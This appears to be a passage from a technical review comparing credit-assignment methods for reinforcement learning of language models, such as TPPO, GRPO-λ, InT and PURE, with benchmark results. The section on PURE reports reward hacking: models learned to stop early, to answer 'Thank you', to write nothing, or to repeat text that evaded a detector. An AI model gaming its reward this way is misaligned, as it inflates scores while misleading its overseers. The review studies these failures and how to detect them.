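The critic's problem persists in newer and larger training runs. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PPO critic can at least predict whether the value rises or falls as a response proceeds. They estimated the value at nine points in each response from an 8-billion-parameter model, using 128 continuations per point, and compared the changes between points with the changes the critic predicted. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one response, the model correctly derived that sin²x = 0 but then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated value fell by 0.992 at that step, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

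TPPO changes what the critic computes. An ordinary critic predicts each prefix value separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. The idea comes from Bayes' rule, which has a simple form in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds after a token = odds before × (how often correct traces continue with this token / how often incorrect ones do)

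If the value is 0.5, the odds of success are 1. A token that is three times as common in traces that go on to succeed as in traces that fail raises the odds to 3 and the value to 0.75. A second such token raises the odds to 9 and the value to 0.9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the critic can keep a running total. It still learns only from final outcomes, without extra continuations or step labels.

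The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

These gains are large for a method that adds no sampling, but they are hard to attribute to better estimates of which steps helped. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on traces from the same fixed model, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same training loss. Leaving out the noisiest estimates raised TPPO's figure only to 53.9%.

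The gains may come instead from better estimates of the value. TPPO's critic had smaller errors than PPO's at every position tested on AIME responses. Its predictions also stay between 0 and 1, so a correct trace always gets a positive advantage and an incorrect one a negative advantage. An ordinary critic can predict a value above 1, such as 1.1, and so penalize a correct trace. Keeping an ordinary critic's predictions within range improved on PPO, but by less than the full method did, so the running total seems to help too.

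### Weighting tokens by position

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, try to improve GRPO without a critic or continuations. PPO can pass a signal at one token back to the tokens before it, with a strength that shrinks by a factor λ per token. GRPO-λ applies this rule to GRPO's advantage, which is the same at every token. A token with m tokens after it then gets a total weight of

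1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵐ = (1 − λᵐ⁺¹) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, the last token of a trace has a weight of 1, and tokens far from the end have weights close to 100. In a 5,000-token trace, about 90% of the tokens have weights within 1% of each other. So before PPO's usual limits on the size of updates, the method gives nearly uniform credit, with less weight on the last few hundred tokens. The weights don't depend on the tokens' content, so a miscount gets the same weight as a good idea at the same position.

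Averaged over four training sets and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 42.9% to 45.1%. The headline gain of 4.5 points for this model seems to come from a single training set. Training did not take noticeably longer, but it was less stable, and the model drifted further from its starting point.

Better credit probably does not explain these gains. A variant that puts less weight on the start of the trace, instead of the end, did about as well. The weights also make the updates larger, and Parthasarathi and colleagues limit negative advantages to −0.1 to keep training stable, so failures count for much less than successes. Singh and colleagues found that doubling GRPO's learning rate could match a more elaborate method, so doubling the learning rate and limiting negative advantages are worth trying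 before adding position weights.

### Correcting the first error

All the methods so far spread credit over steps the model has already written. If the model fails every time, none of those steps leads to success, and even perfect estimates of prefix value would be close to zero throughout. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, instead have the model write a better step:

1. Give the model a failed trace and a reference solution to the same problem.
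2. Have it check the steps in order, find the first error, and write one replacement step.
3. Sample 32 continuations from the replacement, and keep it only if at least one ends correct.
4. Fine-tune the model on the sound opening plus the replacement, then train with GRPO as usual.

The opening is often long. When Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first errors in failed traces, more than 60% came after the 50th step.

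Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They then made 32 new attempts from each of four starting points.

| What the model continues from | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The failed trace up to its first error | 31 |
| The failed trace including the error | 29 |
| The failed trace up to the error, plus the replacement step | 80 |

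The second and third rows are nearly the same, so by the measure at the start of this section the error deserves almost no blame. The model would usually have failed without it too. The replacement step raised the chance of success much more, but the model would rarely write such a step unaided. When it wrote replacements without seeing the reference solution, they led to success on only 47 problems.

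These counts are safer to rely on than the reported rise in the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%. Solving 29 of the 334 problems with 32 attempts each already requires a success rate of at least 0.27%, so the improvement may be closer to sixfold than to the 22-fold the paper reports.

Fine-tuning on the rest of the successful continuation made the model worse. In a separate test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on the opening and replacement, but only 111 when the training text also included a continuation. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying whole solutions leaves less variety for GRPO to explore. Leaving out the opening also made the model worse, perhaps because it then wrote different openings that the corrections did not fit.

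The next table shows results after 400 GRPO updates. The average covers four competition benchmarks. On two of them, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 34.9% |

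The reported 14-point improvement on IMO-AnswerBench is relative to the untrained model, and GRPO alone provides most of it. InT adds about 2 points on that benchmark and 3 on average. On the hard training problems, InT raised the success rate from 13.5% to 28.8%, so the model learned much more about those problems than it could apply to new ones.

Fine-tuning on reference solutions did worse than no training. InT's replacements are mostly under 200 tokens in traces that average nearly 7,000, so almost all of its training text is in the model's own style. Training on reference solutions makes the model imitate a very different style.

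InT is limited because it requires a worked solution, not just a final answer, and because most hard problems yielded nothing usable. Only 1,076 of 4,048 problems had a replacement that led to at least one success.

### When the model learns to please the scorer

Once trained, a process reward model scores every step right away, without needing continuations or a reference solution. But training on those scores risks the reward hacking that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

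*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traced one such failure to the way reinforcement learning usually calculates a step's credit, by adding its own reward to all later ones. The table uses the scorer's rewards for a real nine-step trace, in which the first three steps set up the problem and the other six try to solve it.

| Step | Reward | Credit as a sum | Credit as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
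| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the three setup steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including step 4, which the scorer rated 0.90. The model can also get a higher total by stopping after step 3, which yields 0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the whole trace. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as "only thinking, not solving".

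Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward in the trace instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that reward as its credit, and later steps get zero. Adding more good steps no longer raises the total. In practice PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. At the setting used in training, steps 1 to 5 would get about −0.66, steps 6 and 7 about −0.58, and the last two almost nothing.

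Taking the minimum step score loses much of the benefit of scoring steps separately. Steps 1 to 4 are sound but get the same blame as the worst step, much as they would under an outcome reward. The minimum can still be used to score the whole trace without an answer key.

That judgment worked about as well as checking answers, at least for a while. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed rewards collapsed by update 25. Training with the minimum instead brought the model's average on five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone and 39.5% before training. It also took about 30% as many updates as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

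Combining the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that extra gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. However, the combination also had the highest average on two other models, by 2 to 3 points.

Adding answer checks has a clearer benefit for stability. With the scorer alone, the model began gaming the scores again at around update 270, even under the minimum. Scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so it rates each step without access to later ones and can give such a reply a high score even though no solution follows. With answer checks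 on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable.

Answer checks don't prevent every collapse. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and at update 361 the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers stopped rewarding repetitive responses, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

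### Learning step scores from final outcomes

PURE's scorer learned from human judgments of individual steps, which are expensive to collect. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a scorer from final outcomes alone, without continuations. They assume that a trace is correct if and only if it contains no errors. The scorer estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and a weighted average of these probabilities, with more weight on the higher ones, has to match the outcome of the trace.

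Suppose a trace has four prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.5. Their weighted average is 0.65 at the setting used in the main experiments, and it rises toward the maximum of 0.9 as the weighting favors higher probabilities more strongly.

Taking the maximum directly would fit the assumption better, but in practice the scorer learned to judge only the finished trace and gave every earlier prefix the same uninformative score. Spreading the weight across prefixes forces it to give the earlier ones informative scores too. A sound opening that often appears in successful traces must then get a low error probability, even if it also appears in failed ones.

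On ProcessBench, the scorer averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative trained without human labels. Jia and colleagues used step labels from one of the benchmark's four parts to help choose the weighting, so the method still relied on some labels. The scorer that Cheng and colleagues trained on human labels reached 57.5. When choosing the best of several complete traces, the weakest-link scorer was right 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next best scorer and 50.2% for majority voting.

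The experiments did not test whether these scores would work as training rewards. The scores would be unreliable rewards when a trace reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, because the scorer learns to rate the flawed steps as good. The scorer takes little compute to train, so a developer could keep retraining it on fresh traces as the model changes, which might make it harder to game.

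### Asking whether each step made progress

Step scores can also come from a general-purpose model that was not trained on the task. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step, they use it to estimate the probability that the step made progress toward completing the task. They then compare this probability with those for other steps in the same group of attempts and add the difference to GRPO's advantage.

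Crediting individual steps gives a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. This happened in the first round of training for 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the added credit raised final success from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld (in rooms seen during training) and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Scoring took under 2% of training time and cost less than $20 per run.

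A progress score measures plausibility, and it can reinforce the wrong behavior. An untrained agent on WebShop usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low and searches score high. When Fan and colleagues compared all steps with one another, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They also tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule that rewarded any valid, new action that had an effect. With this rule, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and after 60 rounds it succeeded on 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO.

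The decision model also takes as input whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores are not forecasts from a partial attempt. Both tests involve agents whose actions, such as opening a fridge, have visible effects. A step in a long derivation often has no visible effect, so the method may work less well on mathematics.

### Choosing a method

If a program can check the answers and the model succeeds on a reasonable fraction of its attempts, GRPO is the baseline that other methods have to outperform, and better step credit can improve only how fast it learns. Alternatives are easier to justify when traces are short enough to sample continuations from their intermediate steps, when nearly every attempt fails, or when few answers can be checked.

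| Situation | Method to try | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers, some successes, about ten steps | Continuations from each step (VinePPO) | Tokens for about 40 more traces per trace | More ordinary traces might help as much |
| Checkable answers, some successes, thousands of tokens | A critic with a running total (TPPO) | Memory and compute for a second network | The critic barely detects which steps helped |
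| The same, with no memory for a critic | Position weights (GRPO-λ) | Almost none | Less stable training |
| Nearly every attempt fails, but worked solutions exist | Corrections at the first error (InT) | One correction and 32 continuations per failed trace | Most problems yield no usable correction |
| Few checkable answers, but a good step scorer | The minimum of step scores, with answer checks on at least a tenth of problems (PURE) | Scoring every trace | The model learns to game the scorer |
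| Agent tasks on which nearly every attempt fails | A decision model | Fees for an outside service | The scores favor the wrong kind of action |

A small test can rule out a bad scorer before training starts. The developer takes a few dozen prefixes, samples five next steps from each, and estimates the value of each step from a few hundred continuations. A scorer that picks the best of the five steps only about 20% of the time is no better than the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured. Passing this test doesn't protect against gaming, because training will lead the model to write steps unlike those in the sample. The developer should check the accuracy of the model's final answers throughout training, and stop if scores rise but accuracy doesn't.
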